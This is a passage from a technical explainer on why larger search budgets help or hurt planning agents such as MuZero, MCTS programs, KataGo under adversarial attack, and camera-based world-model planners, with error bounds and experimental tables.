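Most of the benefit came during training. Using the search for both training jobs raised the median by about 44 points, and using it at test time added about 10 more. (The medians can come from different tasks, so these differences are only approximate.)

Search at test time greatly improved the agent's performance on two of the tasks. In Acrobot, the agent scored about 203 without search and 620 with it. In Go, it won 40% of its games against Pachi without search and 72% with 150 simulations per move, a gain of roughly 235 Elo. Acrobot is a physical balancing task with no opponent, so the benefit isn't limited to strategy games.

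In Sokoban, the policy network alone solved 85% of the puzzles and full MuZero solved 97%, so search cut the failures from 15% to 3%. That could matter a great deal to someone who cares about how often an agent gets stuck. The gain looks modest when measured as a share of full MuZero's score, because the policy network alone reached 88% of it.

Some of these gains may not come from looking ahead. The agents without search sampled their actions from the policy network, so they sometimes took an action other than the most probable one. Full MuZero also sampled, but from visit counts that it weighted increasingly toward the most-visited action as training went on. An agent without search that always took the network's most probable action might have come closer to full MuZero's performance.

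### Raising the budget to 625 simulations

In a second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues varied the search budgets of the fully trained agents for every task except Go, up to 625 simulations. The agents had trained with 10 simulations in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban and 50 in the other five tasks.

Searching with the ordinary budget raised scores by 7.4 percentage points over no search. At 625 simulations, the largest budget, agents scored a median of 4.7 points less than with the ordinary budget, so a typical agent lost much of its gain from search. The largest budget was also a bigger change for some agents than for others, at about 12 times the training budget in Ms. Pacman but more than 60 times in Minipacman.

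Hamrick and colleagues then repeated the test with the same policy network and value function, but replaced MuZero's learned model with each task's true simulator. Using 25, 125 or 625 simulations raised the score by a median of only about 2 points over the baseline across the seven tasks, but in Ms. Pacman 625 simulations more than doubled the score.

The table below shows how the effect varied by task. The correlations between budget and score range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a larger budget always went with a higher score. They measure how consistent the trend was, so even a small gain can have a high correlation.

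| Task | Score without search (full MuZero = 100) | Correlation with learned model | Correlation with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hero | 100.3 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

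With the learned model, scores showed a statistically reliable trend in only three tasks, rising in Acrobot and Sokoban and falling in Minipacman. With the true simulator, scores rose reliably in every task except Hero.

The most striking case is Ms. Pacman. With the learned model, a tester would have found no reliable benefit from more search and might have concluded that the policy network was already about as good as it could be. With the true simulator, the same network supported a score more than twice as high. Part of that gain was unfair because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which can't be determined from the four most recent frames that MuZero receives. Hamrick and colleagues therefore warn that a realistic model might not achieve as much.

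### Learned and true models, with and without guidance

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the learned model more directly. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Breakout. They then ran the search with either the learned model or the true one. In some runs the policy network guided the search as usual, and in others every action had the same prior.

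These runs also used the outcomes of random play inside the model in place of the value function's estimates. This made the search worse than MuZero's normal search, but the results then depended mainly on the model.

Without guidance from the policy network, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than unguided search with the true model. Guidance helped a lot. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, guided search with the learned model did better than the policy network alone once it had enough simulations. It still fell well short of guided search with the true model, so the learned models limited how much search could improve the agents. In Breakout, guided search improved with more simulations but never beat the policy network alone.

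He and colleagues found that the learned model was most accurate for the action sequences the agent was likely to choose. The policy network keeps the search close to those sequences and away from the model's worst errors, but this also makes the search less likely to find a good action that the network has overlooked.

Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without consulting the policy network. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search. They collapsed even with the true simulator, so errors in the value function must have been enough to cause the collapse.

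These experiments could understate how well search works in normal use. When He and colleagues ran their agents with the value function, search did substantially better than sampling from the policy network throughout training in all three tasks. They point out that the value function may have contributed to this advantage, along with the model.

### Board games and Atari games in one study

Comparisons between MuZero's results in Go and Atari usually involve agents with very different training budgets. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero agents more uniformly, with 16 simulations per move in two board games and 18 in three Atari games. They then tested each agent over a wide range of budgets.

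In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), more simulations led to better play. In Pong, the score stayed the same at every budget because the agent could already achieve the best possible result. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues also trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures, so that they could compare predicted futures with real ones. In the board games, the predicted positions stayed close to the real ones even far ahead. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close for about five steps, which is how far ahead MuZero is trained to predict, and then diverged. This fits the idea that the learned model limits the value of long searches in Atari.

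The Ms. Pacman agent scored worse with longer searches, but not because it had already mastered the game. It averaged about 4,500 points, compared with about 7,000 for the human tester in the original MuZero paper and 243,000 for MuZero itself.

### Video games with an exact model

If errors in the learned model were the only obstacle, an agent with a perfect model should keep improving as its search budget grows. *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* (Nelson, 2016) tested plain MCTS on 62 simple arcade-style games from a competition for general game-playing programs. The program had an exact model of each game but no trained network. It simulated up to ten moves ahead, then judged the result by whether it had won or lost, or by its current points if the game had not ended.

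Nelson repeatedly doubled the budget from 1 iteration, or simulation, per move to 1,024. The competition's time limit allowed about 30 iterations, and the program won about 22% of its games at that budget. Its win rate reached 26% at around 256 iterations and then stopped rising.

A tester who recorded only wins would have missed most of what the extra search did, which was to make the program much better at staying alive. Each game lasted at most 1,000 steps, and in most games running out of time counted as a loss. With more iterations, the share of games the program lost before the time limit fell to 22%. In about 52%, it survived to the limit and still lost.

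The value of survival depends on the game. One of the paper's reviewers said that staying alive in Pac-Man is an accomplishment even if the player doesn't clear the maze. Survival means less in Sokoban, where a player can push the boxes into an unsolvable position and then wait until time runs out.

Win rates differed clearly between small and large search budgets in only about a dozen of the 62 games. In more than half, the program rarely won at any budget, and in a few it mostly won even at small ones. In Intersection, its win rate reached 100% at just four iterations. The average win rate over such a collection will change fairly little with budget, even if search makes a big difference in some of the games.

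The ten-move limit is one likely reason for the plateau. If a game requires a 30-move plan, a program that searches only ten moves ahead may not find it, however many iterations it runs. In a web version of the study, *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, Nelson also mentions that this type of MCTS can produce poor estimates in games with random events. A larger budget would not remove either limitation.

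A trained value function can help with the first of these problems, because it estimates what will happen after the search stops. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) used an AlphaZero-style search with trained networks and exact simulators to play versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. Their agents generally played better with more simulations.

One set of tests used four trained agents for each of three games. Each agent ran with four different delays between choosing an action and carrying it out, making 48 combinations. Each combination was tested with several search budgets up to 128 simulations. The best score came at 128 in 36 of the 48 combinations, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Since 128 was the largest budget tested, scores might have kept rising beyond it.

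Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake are hardly more strategic than the games in which MuZero gained little. Their exact simulators probably explain an important part of the difference in results, but Muppidi and colleagues also used different networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

### Has the policy network already absorbed the search?

MuZero trains its policy network on the search's choices, so the network can gain from the search. Each new search then starts from a better network and can improve on it again. After enough rounds, the network alone may select actions that once took a long search to find.

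The two-action agent from the first section shows how large this effect can be. It started with a prior of 0.9 for A, the worse action, and needed about 400 simulations to switch to B. Suppose it now trains with only 100 simulations per decision, and its policy network copies the search's visit shares exactly after each round. The first search gives A 75 of the 100 visits, so A's prior falls to 0.75. The second search gives A about 55 visits and the third about 36. After three rounds, the network prefers B without any search, so a larger budget at test time would not change the agent's choice.

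The results for MuZero fit this account well. Its policy network played Atari well without search, and in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments most of the benefit of search came through training. In many tasks, as He and colleagues suggest, MuZero's policy may also have converged on the optimal one, which would leave search with little to improve. On this view, a flat capability curve is a sign of successful training, and a tester has little reason to worry about unused ability.

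But the network can learn only from what the search finds. If the two-action agent trained with 25 simulations instead of 100, all of them would go to A, and training would push A's prior towards 1. The network and the search would then both wrongly favor A, even at much larger test budgets. MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, which makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

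What the network learns may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the true simulator, search helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes, although it never made up for having trained on fewer. With the learned model, search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. A test on familiar mazes could therefore underestimate how much search matters elsewhere, but an agent may need a better model to benefit from search.

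Another objection is that many popular tasks are too easy to show what search can do. An agent that already gets a perfect score in Pong can't score higher with more search, whether or not it could plan well in a harder game. Hamrick and colleagues raise this concern about their own tasks. In most of them, agents trained with searches only two steps deep did about as well as the others, and they did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. The researchers conclude that many commonly used environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

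Easy tasks can't explain every flat curve, because in some cases better plans were available but the agent failed to choose them. In robot control, for example, *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports that an agent succeeded 51.6% of the time when it chose among 16 candidate plans by their learned value, compared with 50.2% for a random choice and 59.4% for the best possible choice.

Search can also greatly improve agents that are already strong. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search with an exact emulator to superhuman Atari agents, without changing their weights. At first the search often lowered scores, because the agents' value estimates were unreliable for actions they rarely took. After the researchers corrected for this, scores rose as the search looked further ahead, and more than doubled in several games. Testing the agents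 only without search would have missed this gain. The agents had been trained with Rainbow, which uses no search, so they hadn't already benefited from it and probably had more to gain than MuZero would.

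## Why does extra search stop helping, and when does it do harm?

Looking further ahead makes an agent rely less on its value function and more on its model. Extra search stops helping once it adds more error through the model than it removes from the value function, and past that point it can lower the agent's score. Even with an exact model, search can do harm if the evaluations at the ends of its lines are misleading. Some errors remain even with very large budgets. An attacking program that loses to human amateurs has won most of its games against the superhuman Go program KataGo, even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

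### How errors shrink and grow with depth

Take an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead. For each plan, it adds up the rewards its model predicts, then adds the value function's estimate for the state at the end. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The plan's estimated worth is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(s_H)$$

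where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $s_H$ is the predicted final state and $\hat V$ is the value function.

If the model is perfect, all the rewards are right and only the last term can be wrong. If the value function is never off by more than $\epsilon_v$, the whole estimate is off by at most $\gamma^H\epsilon_v$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, looking 10 steps ahead leaves 35% of the value function's error, and 20 steps leaves 12%.

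An imperfect model also adds errors. At each step, the imagined future has at most an $\epsilon_m$ chance of diverging from the real one, so the chance that they have diverged after $t$ steps is at most $t\epsilon_m$. The predicted reward at step $t$ can therefore be wrong by up to $t\epsilon_m$ times the largest possible reward, and the value estimate at the final step, $H$, by up to $H\epsilon_m$ times the largest possible value. Discounting reduces these errors, but each extra step still adds another.

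*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a similar result for fixed-length tasks without discounting. The error in the predicted states grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the error in value grows roughly with the square of that number. If no single reward exceeds 1, the value error is at most 45 times the one-step error in a 10-step task and 190 times that error in a 20-step task.

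### A bound that contains both errors

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, put the two kinds of error into one formula. It limits how much reward an agent can lose by looking $H$ steps ahead with an imperfect model and value function, compared with acting optimally:

$$J^{*} - J_{H} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\left[\gamma^{H}\epsilon_v \;+\; \epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^{t} + H\gamma^{H}V_{\max}\right) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2}\right]$$

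- $J^{*}$ is the expected discounted reward of the best possible policy, and $J_H$ is that of the agent.
- $\epsilon_v$ is the value function's largest error in any state.
- $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest one-step error, measured as total variation distance. This is the biggest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states.
- $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value estimate (the smallest are 0).
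- $\epsilon_p$ is the planner's own error, meaning how far its chosen plan falls short of the best plan according to its model.

The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate the plan it picks and also underrate a better one. The fraction $1/(1-\gamma^H)$ equals $1+\gamma^H+\gamma^{2H}+\dots$, where each term after the first adds the discounted loss from another $H$ steps of the task.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead helps when the value function's errors are larger than the model's, which they expect when training data is scarce. The formula assumes that the planner searches to one fixed depth, whereas MCTS searches some lines much deeper than others. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the tree search in AlphaGo and MuZero as an approximate version of this kind of multi-step planning, so the same trade-off should apply to them, though less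 exactly.

A larger search budget can increase the depth $H$, or it can reduce $\epsilon_p$ at the same depth by letting the planner consider more plans. In the formula, only the increase in depth gives the model's errors more weight. Extra search at a fixed depth can still increase the actual loss, because the formula gives only an upper bound on it.

For example, suppose a planner has an exact estimate of one plan's value, 0.6. It also considers some worse plans, each with a true value of 0.5, whose estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one worse plan, the planner wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten, at least one has an estimate above 0.6 in 82% of cases, and with a hundred this happens practically every time. The chosen plan's average true value falls from 0.584 to 0.518 and then to 0.5, while its average estimated value rises. A policy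 network that keeps the search away from poorly modeled plans protects against this.

### The best depth for two models

To see how deep an agent should search, suppose a task pays a single reward of at most 1, so $R_{\max} = V_{\max} = 1$. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_v = 0.01$, and assume a perfect planner ($\epsilon_p = 0$). We compare two models, one with $\epsilon_m = 0.001$ and one with $\epsilon_m = 0.0001$.

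At a depth of 5 with the worse model, the value function contributes $0.590 \times 0.01 = 0.0059$ inside the brackets. The model contributes $0.001 \times (7.33 + 2.95) = 0.0103$. Multiplying their sum by $2/(1-0.590) = 4.88$ gives 0.079. The same calculation at other depths gives these limits on the loss:

| Depth $H$ | $\epsilon_m = 0.001$ | $\epsilon_m = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.182 |
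| 2 | 0.112 | 0.088 |
| 5 | **0.079** | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.0191 |
| 19 | 0.130 | **0.0158** |
| 30 | 0.157 | 0.0165 |

The best depth is 5 steps with the worse model and 19 with the better one. In terms of budget, the difference is far larger. With two actions per state, a complete search takes 62 nodes to reach a depth of 5 and about a million to reach 19. (MCTS would need fewer, because it skips most of the tree.)

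A better value function lowers the best search depth. If the model's error stays at 0.001 and the value function's error also falls to 0.001, the best depth drops to 2. An agent may therefore gain little from deep search because its value function is already very good.

These depths are only illustrations, since the formula assumes the worst possible errors in every state. It also doesn't always imply a best depth. If the task can give a reward of 1 at every step, $V_{\max}$ is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, and the model's contribution to the limit is the same at every depth, so looking further ahead always lowers the limit. Even a one-step planner uses the model every time it acts, and a single wrong prediction can cause a loss as large as the whole range of values.

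In tests, agents often score best at a certain planning depth and worse beyond it. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests on four simulated control tasks that varied only an agent's planning depth, with its weights fixed. The agent normally plans 6 steps ahead with CEM, and its best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead took more than three times as much computation as normal. At that depth, the agent still beat its normal score on Cartpole but scored 8.8% to 85.8% below normal on the other three tasks. Longer plans are also harder to optimize, so the planner, as well as the model, may have contributed to the lower scores.

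### What happens if someone improves the model

With its worse model, the example agent does best at a depth of 5 and steadily worse at greater depths. If someone later supplied a more accurate model, the same policy network and value function could make use of 19 steps, so a tester who recorded 5 as the useful limit would underestimate what the agent can do. The Ms. Pacman agent from the previous section had this kind of unused capacity, since it gained from long searches only with the true simulator.

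A falling capability curve therefore doesn't show that the policy network and value function have reached their limit. Replacing a learned model technically changes the agent's weights, but it may require no training if a simulator of the task exists.

Better predictions don't guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWM's results on the TwoRoom navigation task, compares three sets of trained weights. The set with the lowest one-step prediction error performed worst on distant goals at both budgets tested. One suggested reason is that a more accurate model makes the planner favour some actions more strongly, which pushes it towards extreme ones. The three sets also differed in how much history they used as input, so accuracy may not be the cause.

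The result is less contradictory than it seems because the $\epsilon_m$ in the formula is the largest error anywhere, including on strange plans that only a planner would try. An ordinary prediction test measures the average error on typical data. That average can fall while the model remains just as inaccurate on the plans the planner searches.

A model can also be accurate in some states and poor in others, so no single planning depth suits a whole task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and sets its planning depth accordingly. The agent learned its policy significantly more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with. Because model accuracy varies by state, a tester can see the average score start to fall at a certain depth even though deeper search would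 still help in many states.

### Short horizons prevent overfitting

A model with random errors can make long plans worse on average, even if it overestimates as often as it underestimates. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting. An agent that estimates its model from limited data can pick a policy that fits chance patterns in that data, and a longer planning horizon gives it more policies to pick from.

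The discount factor controls the planning horizon. The task has a true discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner may use a smaller one, $\gamma$, which corresponds to a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so unless actions tie, planning can produce only one policy, whatever the model predicts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, many more policies can be optimal under some model. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, this is true of at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

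With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner's loss in any state is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could look optimal. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The part after it is the loss from overfitting, which grows with $\gamma$ but halves when the agent has four times as much data. The best horizon therefore gets longer as data accumulates.

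Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. Even with 50 runs, the best planning discount factor averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly 3 steps. In almost all the problems, the best factor rose with more data. The theorem limits the loss in the worst state, while these experiments measure the average over states. Both support using a shorter horizon when data is scarce.

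The researchers then tested MCTS with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot decides which rocks to sample. Limited data was no longer an issue, but the search still had to estimate each action's value from a limited number of simulations. The researchers tried 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations with depth limits of up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth was best every time, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations.

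A depth limit that is best at 5,000 simulations is therefore too low at 100,000, but raising the limit without adding simulations may lower the score. A tester has to vary both the depth limit and the number of simulations to find out how well the agent can perform with the larger budget.

### When deeper search fails with exact rules

In some games, searching deeper leads to worse moves even though the program has a perfect model of the rules and searches every line of play. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated this in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away, and the value of the last square decides who wins. The program evaluates an unfinished position by counting the ones.

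Nau calculated how often a program picks the winning move when one of its two options wins and the other loses, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. He also simulated a related game in which the strength of a position changes gradually from move to move, as it tends to in chess. With 14 moves left to play, the results were as follows:

| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Game with gradual changes |
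|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, the program gets worse with deeper search until it is no better than a coin toss. Searching one move deeper then makes it perfect, because the search can determine the outcome exactly. A tester who stopped at depth 12 would reasonably expect further decline.

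Nau argues that deeper search does harm in Pearl's game because neighboring positions are unrelated. Their evaluations are independent, so a search that repeatedly takes the highest or lowest of many unreliable numbers selects errors. In chess, a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions, so the evaluations deeper in the tree tend to support each other. Poor evaluation near the end of Pearl's game is not the cause, since counting the ones becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks.

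In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighboring positions, and an evaluation that can take only a few distinct values. It appeared in some parts of chess and in some versions of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, but it was not widespread in real games.

Those studies used minimax search, which assumes the best reply at every turn. MCTS averages its results instead. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether extra search can make its decisions worse too. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

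A simple case shows how averaging can mislead. Suppose each player always has two moves and the critical rate is 1, so exactly one move keeps a win. At the root, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong one to a lost position, a difference of 100 percentage points in the share of won positions. One level further down, all the positions below the right move are still won, but so are half of those below the wrong move, because the opponent can blunder. The difference is now 50 points, and it halves with each further level, reaching about 0.1 points after ten. A search that spreads its simulations evenly over a deep tree can then hardly tell the two moves apart, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With ten moves per position, the difference shrinks tenfold at each level.

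Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that more search can lead to worse decisions when the exploration constant is large enough to spread the search evenly across moves. The proof needs a very large constant (about 330 for a search of 100 simulations), but much smaller ones were enough in their experiments. They ran MCTS with 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games per setting, using evaluations modeled on Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. At 0.9, the harm appeared mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

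MCTS is still guaranteed to find the right move eventually, but that can take far more simulations than any tester is likely to allow.

The researchers estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. Yet the chess programs in earlier sections kept getting stronger with more search. Their policy networks probably help by steering simulations towards good moves, which the plain MCTS in this study could not do. An agent's average rating can also rise while it plays worse in a minority of positions, and a tester who looks only at the rating would miss this.

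### KataGo and the errors that search does not remove

An opponent who knows about such positions can steer the game towards them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could query KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights, and they had to play by the normal rules.

The strongest attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

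The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout, while KataGo's budget varied:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Search did help against the attacker, but very slowly. In Elo terms, the attacker's lead fell from about 620 points to about 160, or 41 points for each doubling of KataGo's visits. At that rate, KataGo would need some 160 million visits per move just to break even, and 10 million already takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. (With only 50 games at the largest budgets, this is a rough estimate.)

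The theory from the start of this section helps explain why search does so little here. Looking ahead multiplies the value function's errors by $\gamma^H$, but Go has no discount, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the errors don't shrink. Search normally helps in Go because it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately, and because errors in different positions partly cancel out. In the ring positions, the network's errors are probably much the same throughout the tree, so neither benefit appears until the search reaches the capture.

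An agent's average strength depends on the errors it makes in the positions it usually meets, but an attacker can seek out its largest errors, which determine its worst-case strength. KataGo's ratings were accurate for ordinary opponents but did not indicate that it would lose nearly every game to an opponent that exploited such errors.

A little search can seem to remove a weakness when most of the apparent safety comes from the attacker's failure to adapt. An earlier attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. In both cases, the attacker chose its moves as if KataGo wasn't searching. When it simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate at 8 visits rose to 88%.

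### What the defenses achieved

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, a version using just 32 visits beat the original attacker in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for longer. They also built a defense of their own, which alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. New attackers beat all of these versions:

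| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

The table shows that search and defensive training work better together than either does alone. The undefended KataGo still lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, while three of the four defended versions won most of theirs at 100,000 or fewer. These are still poor results against an opponent that plays badly. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could avoid the trap almost every time. Each version faced a different attacker, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024.

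Tseng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how well extra search protects an agent. They increase the agent's search budget and compare how fast its win rate rises against an attacker and against a copy of itself whose budget stays fixed. Every defended version improved markedly more slowly against the strongest attackers than against its own copy. Elo gains from self-play therefore overstate how much extra search helps against those attackers.

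Search worked well against other attackers. The companion web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes an attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A different attacker won 59% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits, so a tester with only the first attacker might have wrongly concluded that this budget made KataGo safe.

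The weakness also extends beyond convolutional networks like KataGo's. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help.

Defending against attacks may also reduce ordinary strength somewhat. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of its games against the nine-round version, a lead of about 115 Elo. A tester who compared only their ratings would have preferred the undefended version, even though it loses 97% of its games to the original attacker.

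## How do planning budgets affect visual and robotic world-model agents?

Agents that plan from camera images often do about as well with a fraction of the usual search budget. Few studies have tested budgets above the standard one, and their results are mixed. Quadrupling the search helped in a block-pushing task but made no reliable difference in a set of robot-arm tasks. More search can help if the planner hasn't yet tried a good plan, but it usually won't help if the world model scores a bad plan above the good one.

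### From a camera image to an action

LeWM works like most of these agents. An encoder compresses the current camera image into 192 numbers and does the same with a picture of the goal. CEM then samples and refines action sequences. For each sequence, the world model predicts the 192 numbers that would result, and CEM scores the sequence by their squared distance from the goal's numbers. The agent carries out the plan, takes a new image and plans again. In a common version of the test, the goal is 25 environment steps away and the agent has 50 steps to reach it. One plan covers 25 steps, so the agent plans at most twice per attempt, as *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) points out.

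V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, also uses CEM to search for actions that lead to a goal image. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the model carries out only the first action of each plan before planning again, so it can correct mistakes sooner than LeWM but needs a complete search for every action.

TD-MPC2 also plans while it acts, but it learns from rewards, which LeWM doesn't need. *HaM-World* describes a similar planner, which scores each plan by its predicted rewards plus a value estimate for the final state. The agent's policy network provides the starting point for the search and adds 32 plans in each of six rounds. With this help, the planner scores fewer than 1,000 plans per decision, compared with LeWM's 3,000 or 9,000.

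Researchers often reuse planning budgets from earlier work. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner scores 4,500 action sequences per decision for a robot arm but only 120, in a single round, for a navigation task. The smaller number comes from an earlier navigation study that found it sufficient. A Dreamer-style agent, which uses its world model only in training, has no planning budget unless someone adds a planner.

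### How much of the standard budget do agents need?

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues tested five planners on up to four tasks each, for a total of 16 combinations. The tasks were Push-T, TwoRoom, Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) and Reacher (a two-jointed arm moves into a target position). The full budget for the CEM planners was 9,000 scored sequences, in 30 rounds of 300. For each combination, the researchers started with a small budget and raised it until a statistical test indicated that success was at most two percentage points below the full-budget rate. They then compared this smaller budget with the full budget on 100 new episodes.

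Each cell below gives the reduced budget as a share of the full budget, then the success rates with the full and reduced budgets.

| Planner | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 50% (85 → 88) | 13.3% (71 → 74) | 80% (82 → 82) | 30% (91 → 91) |
| Fast-LeWM | 26.7% (95 → 89) | 13.3% (68 → 73) | 80% (82 → 81) | 50% (94 → 94) |
| PRISM | 26.7% (88 → 89) | 6.7% (78 → 82) | not tested | not tested |
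| C-JEPA | 26.7% (82 → 79) | 40% (82 → 85) | not tested | not tested |
| INTACT | 26.7% (95 → 94) | 3.3% (98 → 100) | 3.3% (85 → 100) | 3.3% (100 → 100) |

The sufficient budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget and averaged 30%. Some agents may need less than the table suggests, because a small budget can fail the test simply for lack of evidence. For example, LeWM's sufficient budget on Reacher was 80%, but 70% may work just as well.

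Less planning scored higher in eight of the 16 combinations, the same in four and lower in four. With 100 episodes, most of these differences could be due to chance, but INTACT's result on Reacher almost certainly isn't. It succeeded in all 100 episodes with the smaller budget of 300 sequences and failed in 15 of them with the larger budget. If the budget made no difference, the probability of all 15 favoring the same budget would be about 1 in 16,000.

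INTACT has a policy network that proposes actions directly, and its search starts from that proposal. One round of search keeps the plan close to the proposal, but 30 rounds can move it far away, towards a plan the world model overrates. This probably explains the result on Reacher. On Push-T, however, INTACT needed more than one round. In the 100 episodes the researchers used to choose its budget, it succeeded in 83 with the policy network alone, 88 with a search of 384 sequences, and 96 with either 2,400 or 9,000.

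An agent may behave differently under two budgets even when they give the same score. On Push-T, INTACT's first actions under budgets of 2,400 and 9,000 sequences differed in all 100 episodes. Two episodes succeeded only with the smaller budget and two only with the larger, so the success rate was the same.

The study tested only budgets up to the standard one, so it doesn't show how an agent would perform with 20,000 or 100,000 sequences, even if that agent does equally well with 2,400 and 9,000.

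### Above the standard budget

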